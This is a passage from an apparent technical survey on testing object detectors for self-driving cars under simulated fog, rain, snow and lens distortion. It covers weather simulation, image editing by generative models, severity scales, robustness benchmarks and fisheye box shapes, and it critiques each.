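where R is the rainfall rate in mm/h. The distance d must be in kilometres here, since in metres even light rain would hide everything beyond a few steps. At 100 mm/h, an object 100 m away keeps about half its contrast, as it would in fog with a visibility of 440 m. At 200 mm/h the matching visibility is about 280 m.

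A particle simulator then computes the paths of all drops larger than 1 mm, taking the car's speed into account. For each visible drop, the program picks a ready-made streak image of the right size from a database and bends it to fit the path. A drop gathers light from a 165-degree field of view, much wider than the camera's, so the program estimates the surrounding light from the picture to set the streak's brightness. It blurs streaks that are out of focus and blends them in according to how long each drop stayed in front of a pixel.

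Finally, the program restores the picture's original average brightness, because a camera would adjust its exposure in dull weather. A longer exposure would also blur moving objects, and a higher gain would add noise, but the program simulates neither. It also leaves out clouds, wet surfaces and reflections.

These omissions are serious for driving. Tremblay and colleagues saw dark scenes and out-of-focus drops on the lens in the real rain images of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, but no falling rain. A test that adds only rain streaks therefore simulates an effect that those cameras hardly recorded.

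Drops on the glass need a different method, because each one acts as a small lens. The program in *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) scatters drops over the image and lets neighbouring ones merge. Each pixel inside a drop then shows a different point of the scene, shifted according to the drop's shape and thickness. *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (Hao, You and colleagues, 2026) also models the movement of the water and supplies a mask of the pixels that drops cover. A tester can use such a mask to work out how much of the view, or of a particular pedestrian, is behind water.

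*muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) computes the depth of the water film on a wet road from the rainfall rate and the road's texture, slope and drainage length. This depth determines both how the road looks and how well the tyres grip it, so a simulated car brakes differently on a road that looks wet.

Falling snow resembles rain with larger, slower particles. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022) places flakes at random points in the three-dimensional scene, gives each a randomly rotated shape, projects it into the image and adds out-of-focus blur. The depth of snow on the ground also depends on how long it has been falling. In Chen and colleagues' formula, snowfall equivalent to 2 mm of water per hour builds up to 60 mm in three hours if the snow is a tenth as dense as water.

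### Networks that repaint the weather

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built *DeepRoad* because they found DeepTest's filters unrealistic. The fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed picture, and the rain was a group of lines. They trained an image-to-image network on ordinary driving footage and on 1,000 YouTube frames each of heavy snow and hard rain. The training doesn't require pictures of the same scene in different weather. One part of the network encodes a picture as a list of numbers that should describe the scene regardless of the weather, and another turns the list into a snowy picture. The network is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and a picture translated into snow and back should match the original.

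This approach can produce snow-covered trees and wet roads without a physical formula, but it has no control for severity, so "heavy snow" means whatever the YouTube frames showed. Zhang and colleagues judged by eye that the pictures kept the shapes of roads and trees.

Tremblay and colleagues compared a network of this kind with their own simulation. They asked 67 people to rate the realism of the rain, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

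| Images | Realism |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.77 |
| Network only | 0.68 |
| Network plus simulated rain | 0.52 |
| Simulated rain only | 0.44 |
| Three earlier methods | 0.08 to 0.30 |

The pictures that people found most convincing had errors that matter for a test. In one, the wet street reflected a pole that did not exist. The network also blurred whole images, probably because the real rain pictures it learned from had drops on the lens. People's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a picture is fit for testing. The simulation also has an advantage over the network because the tester knows how much rain it adds.

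Current tools mostly use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, guided by text or another image. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of using them in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. The first edits the whole image according to an instruction, such as "change season to autumn". The second, called inpainting, keeps the road pixels and repaints everything else. The third starts with inpainting, then lightly reworks the whole image, guided by the outlines in the original.

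Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method, and inpainting did best. However, the images were used to test lane-keeping systems, and inpainting is poorly suited to testing object detectors. If the program repaints the pedestrians, they may disappear or change. If it leaves them untouched, they look exactly as they did in clear weather, despite the snow around them.

*IntrinsicWeather* (2025) names the lack of fine control as a key limitation of diffusion editing, and splits the task into removing the existing weather and adding the new. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) rely more on physics in *AutoWeather4D*. Their program estimates the depth, surface direction and material of everything in a driving video. It then adds snow to upward-facing surfaces, adds puddles, ripples and streaks, and computes fog from distance. A diffusion model only finishes the textures,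 and the program limits how much that model can change the scene.

### Checking that the objects survived

Adding fog with Koschmieder's formula can hide a pedestrian but cannot remove or move one. A generative model can remove or move the pedestrian when it adds weather, which makes the original image's label wrong. Testers therefore need to check that the label still matches the altered image before they attribute an error to the detector.

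One common check compares the whole edited image with the original. *WeatherCity* (2026) uses a network to assign each pixel to a class, such as road or person, before and after the edit. It then measures the overlap, weighting each class by how often it occurs, so large areas dominate the score. The 38-by-14-pixel pedestrian in the SMIRK example fills 0.15% of the image, so deleting that person would lower the score by less than half a percentage point. Baresi and colleagues report a false-positive rate as low as 3%, but they check only the road, so an image with a missing pedestrian would pass. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) asks a vision-language model whether both pictures show the same scene, which may also be too broad a question to detect the loss of such a small object.

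To check the vehicles themselves, Liu and colleagues run a detector on the edited video and compare its boxes with the vehicles' known positions. They also crop each vehicle from the original and edited video and compare the two crops using CLIP, a network that measures how similar the contents of images are.

| Tool | Overlap of vehicle boxes | Similarity of vehicle patches |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWeather4D | 0.915 | 0.871 |
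| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 0.913 | 0.837 |
| WAN-FUN 2.2 | 0.888 | 0.794 |
| Ditto | 0.805 | 0.769 |

Averages like these help in choosing a tool, but they do not show whether the objects in any particular image survived the edit. Using a detector for the check is also circular. If it finds no car in the edited fog, either the edit removed the car or the detector failed to find it in the fog, and the test is supposed to measure such failures. Discarding every such image would remove the hardest cases and make the detector under test look better than it is. It is safer to use the automatic check to flag objects that may be missing and have people decide whether each is still there.

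### Which severity scales can go into a requirement

The engineer who writes an input range and the one who tests it have to interpret it the same way. For ImageNet-C's severity levels, this is possible only if both use the same code and image size. Engineers can use the levels to check that a new version of a detector is no worse than the last at level 3, but not to determine in what fog a car may drive.

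Percentages and other open scales have the same weakness, and in one rain and snow tool the picture even changes abruptly between neighbouring settings. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) ties part of its scale to real rain. Its program adds rain and wet surfaces at adjustable intensities, and at settings of 80 to 100 a detector scored about as well as on real rain images. However, the comparison used one detector and different street scenes, and another detector might match at a different setting. WeatherCity uses 40,000 particles for rain and 16,000 for snow, but these counts can't be converted to a precipitation rate without the particles' size, speed and the volume they fill.

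Even the value of β can be misleading because, as *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) warns, it depends on the depth scale. Sakaridis and colleagues' Foggy Cityscapes dataset has values such as 0.01 per metre, while another study used 2, 3 and 4 with depths estimated from single images. A β value can be converted into a visibility only if the depths are in metres.

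Papers also use different words for the same visibility in fog. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) calls a visibility of 300 to 500 m "heavy" fog, while Mohamed and Huang call anything above 300 m mild haze and treat 150 m as moderate. *SynFog* (2024) takes its names for fog levels from a Chinese national standard, which gives them a fixed meaning.

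Visibility in metres is the best of these scales for writing a requirement. Instruments can measure it on a real road, it does not depend on the detector, and together with distance it determines how much contrast remains. An engineer could write that, in daylight fog with a visibility of at least 100 m, the detector must find pedestrians up to 50 m away. Pedestrians within that range keep at least 22% of their clear-air contrast, so the requirement does not include anyone completely hidden by the fog.

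Rain rate, in millimetres per hour, is also measurable, but it describes rain less completely. In Tremblay and colleagues' model, it determines the veil and the number and size of the drops in the air. It does not determine how wet the road is, how dark the sky is, or how much water sits on the windscreen, which also depends on the wipers and the car's speed. A usable rain requirement would have to specify these separately, for example rain of up to 50 mm/h by day, on a wet road, with drops covering at most 5% of the camera's view.

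## How much accuracy detectors lose in bad weather

Researchers measure the loss in two ways. Some fix a set of conditions, such as five strengths of fog, score the detector under each one and average the scores. Others take a single image, thicken the fog in small steps and record the strength at which the detector's output first changes too much. The first method makes it easy to compare detectors, but the second is better suited to a tolerance criterion because it gives a limit on the input range.

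### The 2019 benchmark and its averages

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues adapted the ImageNet-C filters to images of any size and applied them to COCO and two other public test sets, Pascal VOC (also everyday photographs) and Cityscapes (street scenes). The damaged versions, Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, use the same 15 types of damage at the same five levels. Developers are not supposed to train on these 15 types, because the benchmark measures how well a detector handles types of damage that were not in its training data.

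The main score is the mean performance under corruption (mPC). Dividing it by the score on undamaged images gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P(c, s) is the detector's score on damage type c at level s. The score is mAP@50:95 for COCO and Cityscapes and mAP@50 for Pascal VOC.

| Detector | Test set | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
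|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% |

Detectors lost the most accuracy on the street scenes, which contain many small objects. Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector at the time, kept almost two thirds of its score on COCO.

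A higher rPC does not always mean that a detector loses fewer points. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with four backbones (the part of the network that turns the image into features). The strongest backbone raised the clean COCO score by 5.0 points and mPC by 5.2, so the detector still lost about 18 points. Its rPC rose from 50% to 57% because it started from a higher score.

Newer detectors show much the same pattern. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that image damage lowered the COCO score of Faster R-CNN from 37.6 to 17.5, of YOLOv5s from 39.8 to 19.9 and of YOLOv8s from 46.1 to 25.5. Each lost about 20 points, although rPC rises from 47% for Faster R-CNN to 55% for YOLOv8s. All seven detectors they tested with ordinary training lost between 19 and 22 points. Their own training method raised the score of YOLOv5s on damaged images by 2.2 points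 and lowered its score on clean images by 0.7.

Only four of the 15 damage types in these averages are weather, and rain is not among them. The other eleven are noise, blur and digital faults such as heavy compression. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) gives separate results for Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, combined with a method that adjusts it to the test images. This combination averaged 24.1 over all 15 types, 38.9 over the four weather types and 18.7 over the other eleven. It scored 45.3 in fog, so an engineer who wants to know about fog needs the separate fog result. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that without such adjustment, strong noise or pixelation reduces Grounding DINO's mAP almost to zero.

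The severity levels are uneven too. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each level changes COCO images. Frost changed the images less at level 4 than at level 3 on two of their three measures, and snow at levels 2 and 3 produced almost the same pixel error. Level 3 fog from a tool that imitates camera faults changed the images more than ImageNet-C's level 5 fog, both in pixel error and on a learned measure of visual difference.

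However, pixel error would not make a better severity scale. Michaelis and colleagues found that the types of damage that changed pixels most tended to harm Faster R-CNN slightly less. Impulse noise, which changes only a few pixels, does far more harm than fog, which changes almost every pixel but leaves local shapes recognisable.

### What fog of a known visibility costs

Michaelis and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, at attenuation coefficients that convert to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 m:

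| Visibility | Ordinary training | Training with repainted images added |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| 600 m | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| 300 m | 25.1 | 29.9 |
| 150 m | 18.7 | 26.2 |

These figures are more useful for setting a tolerance than an average over 15 filters, because an engineer can see how much accuracy the detector loses in a particular fog. With ordinary training, the detector lost 17% of its score in fog with 600 m visibility, although an object 50 m away keeps 78% of its contrast in such fog. Distant objects probably account for much of the loss, since an object 200 m away keeps only 37% of its contrast.

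For the last column, the team trained the network on the original images and a copy of each one repainted with the textures of a randomly chosen painting, to make the network depend less on texture. The accuracy loss at 150 m fell from 49% to 28%, even though the training images contained no added fog.

### Five detectors in real fog, rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues also used real weather images. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and tested it on other images from the same collection. It scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Many of the images labelled rainy show only a wet road, so the small drop in rain may understate the effect of rainfall. Darkness lowered the score more than rain or snow did. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

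In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested them on real images from a different dataset, ACDC: 490 in fog, 1,661 in rain, 496 in snow and 487 at night. They computed each loss in mAP@50 as a percentage of the detector's score on 3,563 clear BDD100K images.

| Detector | Clear mAP@50 | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Weather Robustness Index |
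|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% | 0.80 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% | 0.69 |

Three of the detectors show zero loss in fog because they did better there than in clear weather, and Mahin and colleagues record any improvement as a loss of zero. Faster R-CNN's class scores, for example, average 60.0 in fog and 55.9 on the clear images. Fog is unlikely to have helped, and the improvement probably comes from other differences between the two datasets. The clear images come from BDD100K, which shows American roads, and the foggy ones from ACDC, which shows Swiss roads filmed with different cameras. The foggy images may contain easier scenes. The same differences could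 make the losses in rain, snow and darkness look larger or smaller than they are. To isolate the effect of weather, the clear baseline would have to come from ACDC's own cameras and streets.

The Weather Robustness Index in the last column is the mean score over the four ACDC conditions divided by the clear score. Mahin and colleagues call a detector "highly robust" at 0.90 or above, moderately robust from 0.80, moderately weak from 0.70 and weak below that. They do not derive these bands from accidents, stopping distances or anything else outside the index. The labels also depend on which conditions go into the mean. One of the four is night, which is not weather, and leaving it out moves all five detectors up a band. Faster R-CNN rises to 0.91 and becomes "highly robust", and YOLO11m rises to 0.84.

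Like rPC, the index is a ratio, so it can favour a detector that starts from a low score. Faster R-CNN has the best index of the five detectors, but YOLO11m has a higher mAP@50 in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These results therefore support choosing YOLO11m for winter driving.

### Which objects disappear

Losses differ greatly between classes. These are the figures for YOLO11m, with the number of objects in the night images:

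| Class | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Objects at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 21.6% | 2,000 |
| Person | 10.2% | 23.6% | 10.0% | 34.6% | 829 |
| Bus | 0% | 52.0% | 58.2% | 77.7% | 57 |
| Truck | 0% | 21.3% | 38.1% | 91.0% | 22 |

Each class has equal weight in mAP, so the 79 buses and trucks make up half the night score, although they are less than 3% of the objects. For cars and people alone, YOLO11m's loss at night is 27% instead of 54%, and DETR's, the largest in the study, is 39% instead of 62.9%. Chance also matters with so few trucks. Each of the three YOLO models found 5 of the 22 trucks, and finding one more would have raised its truck recall by 4.5 percentage points.

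Mahin and colleagues attribute the large losses for buses to poor light and contrast. But differences in appearance between Swiss and American buses could produce a similar result, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

The results for people are based on more examples and matter more for safety. YOLO11m found 55% of the people in the clear images, 42% in rain and 36% at night.

### Confidence scores in bad weather

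Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence scores remained believable. They sorted each detector's boxes into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of boxes that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of boxes in bin m, and N is the total number of boxes. An ECE of 0.20 means that confidence and correctness differ by 20 percentage points on average.

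The three YOLO models' error never exceeded 0.022 and was slightly lower in bad weather than in clear weather. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a detector finds the objects. A missed pedestrian has no box, so it has no confidence score to include in the calculation. YOLOv8m lost more than half its mAP@50 at night, while its calibration error was only 0.014. The error can also stay small when a detector outputs many low-confidence boxes that are nearly all wrong.

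Bad weather can push an object's confidence score below the threshold a car uses in operation, so the car misses the object. mAP does not count these misses because it hardly depends on the size of the scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a separate threshold for each weather condition can recover the missed objects.

### Searching for the first failure

Instead of averaging over fixed levels, Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, look for the weakest effect that changes the answer. They write a detector's output as M(x) = ⟨c, p⟩, where c is the class of an object and p its box. Two outputs are close if the class is the same and the boxes overlap enough:

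M(x) ≈ M(x′) if c = c′ and overlap(p, p′) > δ

The first failure coefficient of an image is the lowest effect strength at which the detector's output is no longer close to its output on the original image. To find it, the program runs the detector on the original, then on the image with the effect at 2.5% strength, 5%, and so on up to 100%, stopping as soon as the outputs are no longer close. The average first failure coefficient is the average over all images.

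Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. They tested four detectors under seven effects: fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening. The table gives the average first failure for fog, rain and snow, ± the standard deviation across images. It also gives the average over all seven effects.

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
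| Faster R-CNN | 70.0% ± 18.4 | 62.1% ± 20.4 | 36.5% ± 17.8 | 71.9% |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1% ± 27.5 | 40.2% ± 23.9 | 15.1% ± 17.7 | 43.5% |
| YOLOv5s | 59.0% ± 26.1 | 39.4% ± 25.9 | 19.3% ± 23.3 | 43.0% |
| Detectron2 | 54.2% ± 25.1 | 40.4% ± 20.9 | 12.5% ± 20.1 | 39.6% |

The lighting effects raise the averages in the last column considerably. Faster R-CNN never failed under brightening, which counts as 100%, and it withstood darkening up to 98.8% on average. Its average for fog, rain and snow alone is 56.2%. Averages across effects mean little anyway, because 50% fog is not necessarily as severe as 50% snow.

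The coefficients measure how long a detector's original answer stays the same, whether or not it was correct. Faster R-CNN can therefore rank first in this table even though YOLO11m was more accurate in every condition that Mahin and colleagues tested. The results also depend on δ, whose value Pettersen and Zhu do not give.

A more serious limitation is that Pettersen and Zhu reduced each output to a single object, the one detected with the highest confidence. Suppose that object is a nearby car on a street with three pedestrians. The detector can miss all three pedestrians in the fog and the relation still holds, as long as the car's box stays in place. Conversely, if there are two cars and the fog raises the second car's confidence above the first's, the relation fails even though the detector still finds both. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that this simplification may have caused errors,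 and propose extending the method to several objects.

### Why 70% is not a safe limit

Pettersen and Zhu conclude from Faster R-CNN's average of 70% in fog that the detector can be expected to fail in fog thicker than 70% and is dangerous to rely on there. They call this limit actionable safety information. But the limit is useful only if the detector works below it, and on many images the detector fails in much thinner fog.

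Let S(i) be the share of images that have not yet failed at strength i. Because strengths run from 0 to 1, the average first failure equals the area under S:

average first failure = ∫₀¹ S(i) di

An average of 70% means that the detector has not yet failed on 70% of the images, averaged over all fog strengths from none to the maximum. It does not show the fog strength at which failures begin. The same average could come from a detector that fails on every image once fog reaches 70% of the maximum, or from one that fails on 30% of images in the thinnest fog and never on the rest.

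The standard deviation gives a rough estimate of how widely the images vary. If Faster R-CNN's first failures followed a bell curve with a mean fog strength of 70% and a standard deviation of 18.4 points, half of the images would have failed by 70%, about one in six by 52% and one in twenty by 40%. For YOLOv11s, one in twenty would have failed by 16%. The two detectors therefore differ by 24 points in the fog strength at which 5% of images would have failed, compared with 9 points on average. This estimate doesn't work for snow, where three of the four standard deviations are larger than their means, so many images must fail in very light snow while a few withstand much heavier snow.

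Pettersen and Zhu suggest combining the average with the standard deviation. A more direct way to set a limit would be to choose a permitted failure rate, such as 1%, and find the strength at which the detector reaches it. That takes far more than 100 images. Even if none of 100 randomly chosen images failed below some strength, the true failure rate there could still be almost 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

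The limit would also need a physical unit. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that fog strength has to be matched to visibility, and rain strength to millimetres per hour, before the thresholds are useful in practice.

### Failures that come and go

A detector may fail in light fog, recover in slightly thicker fog and fail again in even thicker fog. Pettersen and Zhu call a detector monotonic if, once it fails on an image, it also fails at every greater strength. They leave open whether real detectors are monotonic.

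If failure were monotonic, the search would need far fewer tests. With steps of 2.5%, the program may have to test 40 altered versions of an image. A binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time, needs at most six. But suppose the detector fails between 20% and 30%, works again up to 60% and then fails for good. A binary search finds no failure at 50%, continues only with greater strengths and reports a first failure just above 60%, so it misses the earlier one. The step-by-step search reports 20%, which is the right answer for a requirement that covers every strength up to a limit. It can still miss a failure that begins and ends between two steps.

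A detector can plausibly fail on an image at one weather strength and recover at a higher one. A box whose overlap is close to δ can cross that limit in both directions as its edges shift. The best-recognised object can change and change back. If the rain tool places its streaks at random for every image, a streak may cover a pedestrian's head at 20% strength and miss it at 25%. Average accuracy does not show this, because individual failures and recoveries largely cancel out. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* reports a steady decline in mAP, but results on single images could still be erratic.

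The weather tool can also cause the irregularities. In the rain tests, the average confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at about 40% and again at about 60%. In snow, it dropped between 0% and 2.5% and then gradually recovered as the snow grew heavier. Since every detector reacted at the same strengths, Pettersen and Zhu attribute the irregularities to the tool. The low averages for snow may be due largely to the drop at the first step, because a detector that fails at 2.5% gets a coefficient of 2.5% even if it would pass at 30%.

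Before searching for a limit, a tester should check that each step makes the weather worse, and keep the positions of rain streaks and snowflakes fixed while increasing their strength. It also helps to continue after the first failure and record every strength at which the detector fails. An isolated failure at 20% has a different cause, and perhaps a different remedy, than failure at every strength from 20% up.

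### Training on synthetic weather

Pettersen and Zhu repeated the search with four versions of a detector that finds cones for a driverless racing car. The first version had no training on bad weather, and its average first failure over the seven effects was 83.9%. Additional training on synthetic images of all seven effects, and on more orange cones, raised this to 89.6%. Two further rounds of training, one with more synthetic images and one with real images of bad conditions, led to a slight decline.

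The gain came mainly from lighting. The first failure rose from 65% to 92.5% under sun flare and from 86.7% to 100% under brightening. Together, these increases add 5.8 points to the seven-effect average, slightly more than its total gain of 5.7. Rain and darkness improved by 2 to 5 points, and fog changed inconsistently. Snow got worse, with the untrained version reaching 72.4% and the best trained version 69.7%. The snow effect behaves oddly at low strengths, so that small difference may not reflect real snow.

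## Lens distortion that moves and bends objects

A different lens can change a pedestrian's position and shape in the image, so the tester has to work out where the detector's box should now be.

### How a lens moves points

A pinhole camera, the ideal that engineers compare lenses with, shows every straight line in the scene as a straight line. Real lenses bend lines because their magnification changes with distance from the image centre. In barrel distortion the magnification falls towards the edge, so points move inwards and straight lines bulge outwards. In pincushion distortion it rises, so points move outwards and lines bow towards the centre. The same polynomial describes both:

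r′ = r(1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴)

Here r is a point's distance from the centre in a pinhole image, and r′ is its distance in the real image. Both are measured in focal lengths, so with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 800 pixels from the centre has r = 0.8. A negative k₁ gives barrel distortion and a positive k₁ gives pincushion distortion. The k₂ term matters mainly near the edge of the image.

If a lens element sits off-centre or at a slight tilt, points also shift in ways that are not symmetric around the centre. Two tangential coefficients, p₁ and p₂, add these shifts to a point's coordinates x and y:

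Δx = 2p₁xy + p₂(r² + 2x²)

Δy = p₁(r² + 2y²) + 2p₂xy

With p₂ = 0.001, a point 800 pixels to the right of the centre moves another 1.9 pixels to the right. The radial and tangential terms together form the Brown-Conrady model, which many common software packages include, as Jakab, Deegan and colleagues (2024) note in *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation*.

The polynomial turns a pinhole position into a distorted one, and going back requires a numerical search. The division model, which Kabbani, Le Pessot and colleagues (2025) use in *Radial Distortion in Face Images*, works in the other direction:

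r = r′ / (1 + λr′²)

With λ = −0.114, the division model gives the same shift at 800 pixels as the polynomial with k₁ = −0.1, and the two differ by less than a pixel at 400 pixels. The division model also turns every straight line into a circular arc, which makes bent objects easier to describe.

Neither model suits a lens with a field of view of 180 degrees or more. A pinhole camera shows a point at a distance of f · tan θ from the image centre, where f is the focal length and θ is the angle between the incoming light and the camera's axis. This distance becomes infinite at 90 degrees, so fisheye models calculate the distance directly from the angle. The table gives the distances for a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

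| Model | Distance from centre | At 60° | At 85° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinhole | f · tan θ | 1,732 px | 11,430 px |
| Stereographic | 2f · tan(θ/2) | 1,155 px | 1,833 px |
| Equidistant | f · θ | 1,047 px | 1,484 px |
| Equisolid | 2f · sin(θ/2) | 1,000 px | 1,351 px |
| Orthographic | f · sin θ | 866 px | 996 px |

Real fisheye lenses follow none of these exactly. WoodScape, a public set of fisheye images from cars, uses the polynomial a₁θ + a₂θ² + a₃θ³ + a₄θ⁴.

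### Calibration and undistortion

To find the coefficients of a lens, an engineer photographs a flat chessboard pattern of known size from many angles. Software locates the corners of the squares in each photograph. It then searches for the focal length, image centre, distortion coefficients and position of the board in each photograph that together best predict where the corners appear.

The usual measure of calibration quality is the average distance between predicted and actual corners, but it can be misleading. The k₁ term shifts a point in proportion to r³, so corners near the edge of the image provide most of the information about k₁. If the board stays near the middle of every photograph, the average error can be tiny even when k₁ is wrong.

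Once the coefficients are known, software can undo the distortion. For each pixel of the corrected image, it computes the matching position in the original and copies the colour from there. If the position falls between pixels, it blends the neighbouring ones.

### Moving the boxes with the image

Suppose a perfect detector runs on a pinhole image and on the same image with k₁ = −0.1. In the pinhole image, a box 40 pixels wide is centred 800 pixels to the right of the image centre, so its sides are at 780 and 820 pixels. The distortion moves them to 733 and 765. The box shifts about 51 pixels inwards and narrows to about 32 pixels, so it no longer overlaps the original box and the IoU is 0. A tester who kept the old label would record a miss and a false alarm for a correct detection. The expected box therefore has to be equivariant, meaning that it changes with the image.

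In *The Differentiable Lens*, Côté, Mannan and colleagues (2022) simulated simple lenses for car cameras. To adjust a box for the distortion, they shifted the midpoint of each side and drew a new upright box around the four shifted points. They moved the labelled boxes this way during training. For scoring, they corrected the predicted boxes instead, which lets them compare different lenses against the same labels.

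Lens distortion shifts the corners of a box by different amounts because they lie at different distances from the image centre, so the warped box is no longer a rectangle. The new upright box therefore depends on which points the tester follows. For example, suppose a large vehicle's box runs from 500 to 900 pixels right of the centre and from 100 to 400 pixels below it. With k₁ = −0.1, a box drawn through the shifted midpoints of the four sides measures 337 × 279 pixels, while a box around the four shifted corners measures 347 × 292. The IoU between them is 0.93, which is below COCO's strictest threshold of 0.95 before any detector has run. If the labels include the object's exact outline, the tester can avoid the choice by warping the outline and drawing the box around that.

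### What a calibration error costs

Calibration never gives k₁ exactly. An error of 0.005 shifts a point at r = 0.8 by 0.005 × 0.8³ × 1,000 pixels, or about 2.6 pixels. That shift lowers the IoU to 0.88 for a box 40 pixels wide and to 0.59 for a box 10 pixels wide. At r = 0.4, the same error shifts a point by only 0.3 pixels.

An engineer can also start from the output tolerance and work back to the calibration. A box of width w keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 if it shifts by no more than w/3, so the error in k₁ must satisfy

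|error in k₁| ≤ w / (3 · f · r³)

The limit for the 10-pixel box is 0.0065. That leaves no margin for the detector's own errors, so a practical limit would have to be tighter.

If the lens is known, uncertainty about its distortion matters more than the distortion itself, and the input range should cover the error in k₁ as well as k₁. A cap on the distortion makes more sense when photographs come from unknown cameras. For example, Kabbani and colleagues cite the standard ISO/IEC 39794-5, which limits magnification distortion to 7% in face images on identity documents.

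### Box shapes for fisheye cameras

Four fisheye cameras can give a full view around a car, which helps with parking and slow manoeuvres. Their distortion is so strong that an upright box fits many objects badly. A truck near the edge of the image curves like a banana, and its box contains a lot of empty road. In an example from *Let's Go Bananas* (Yogamani, Sistu and colleagues, 2025), the detector found both cars beside a free parking space, but their boxes extended into the gap, so the car's map marked the space as occupied.

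Yogamani and colleagues compared upright boxes, rotated boxes, ellipses, polygons, and curved boxes on WoodScape's 10,000 images, which come from lenses with a 190-degree view. The curved box has two straight sides and two circular arcs. The arcs fit well because the division model matches WoodScape's polynomial to within a pixel. The researchers also built a version of the curved box that accounts for vanishing points, where lines that are parallel in the scene meet in the image.

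First they measured how closely each shape can follow an object's exact outline, without a detector. The upright box scored 35 points lower in mean IoU than a polygon with 24 corners. The gains were much smaller once detectors had to predict the shapes. The plain curved box raised mAP by 0.7 points over the upright box, and the version with vanishing points raised it by 3. In a separate comparison by image region, the curved box helped only away from the centre:

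| Shape | Mean IoU, central region | Mean IoU, outer region |
|---|---|---|
| Upright box | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| Curved box | 33.6 | 32.8 |

The 24-corner polygon was the most accurate shape, but drawing one by hand takes roughly ten times as much work as drawing a simpler shape, and training took more than three times as long.

These differences come mostly from how tightly each shape fits the object. When the team scored each detector against labels in its own shape, the mAP values were close together. Exceptions included a strongly bent truck that only the curved-box and polygon detectors found. A tolerance for a fisheye camera therefore has to be defined for a particular shape. It could also limit the error in something the car uses directly, such as the point where a pedestrian's feet meet the road.

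### Tests of ordinary detectors under radial distortion

Distortion is likely to harm a detector trained without it. Many detectors use convolutional networks, which apply the same filters everywhere in the image. As Jakab and colleagues explain, this assumes that an object looks the same wherever it appears, which is false for a fisheye image. It is harder to establish how much a given k₁ reduces accuracy. In their 2024 survey, they describe the literature on optical faults and driving software as sparse.

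*Demonstrating Radial Distortion Perturbations* is a worked example for NRTK, a software toolkit that alters test images. It isolates radial distortion but uses only one drone photograph. The detector YOLO11n found 23 objects in the original: 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle. The program then distorted the photograph at 30 strengths, with k₁ from 0.001 to 0.2, and compared the new detections with the original ones. The mAP@50 fell almost linearly as k₁ increased, with small recoveries along the way.

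The slope of that line means little with so few objects. The single motorcycle counts as much toward the score as all 15 cars together. The k₁ values also can't be reused in other software, because NRTK measures distances on a scale from −1 to 1 across the image and uses positive values for barrel distortion.

It is unclear from the demonstration whether the reference boxes moved with the image. If they stayed in place, the score would fall even for a perfect detector. Small objects lost less accuracy than larger ones, which suggests that the boxes did move, because boxes left in place should penalise small objects most. NRTK's explanation is that a small object spans less of the distortion and so changes shape less. The small objects may also have been closer to the centre of this photograph.

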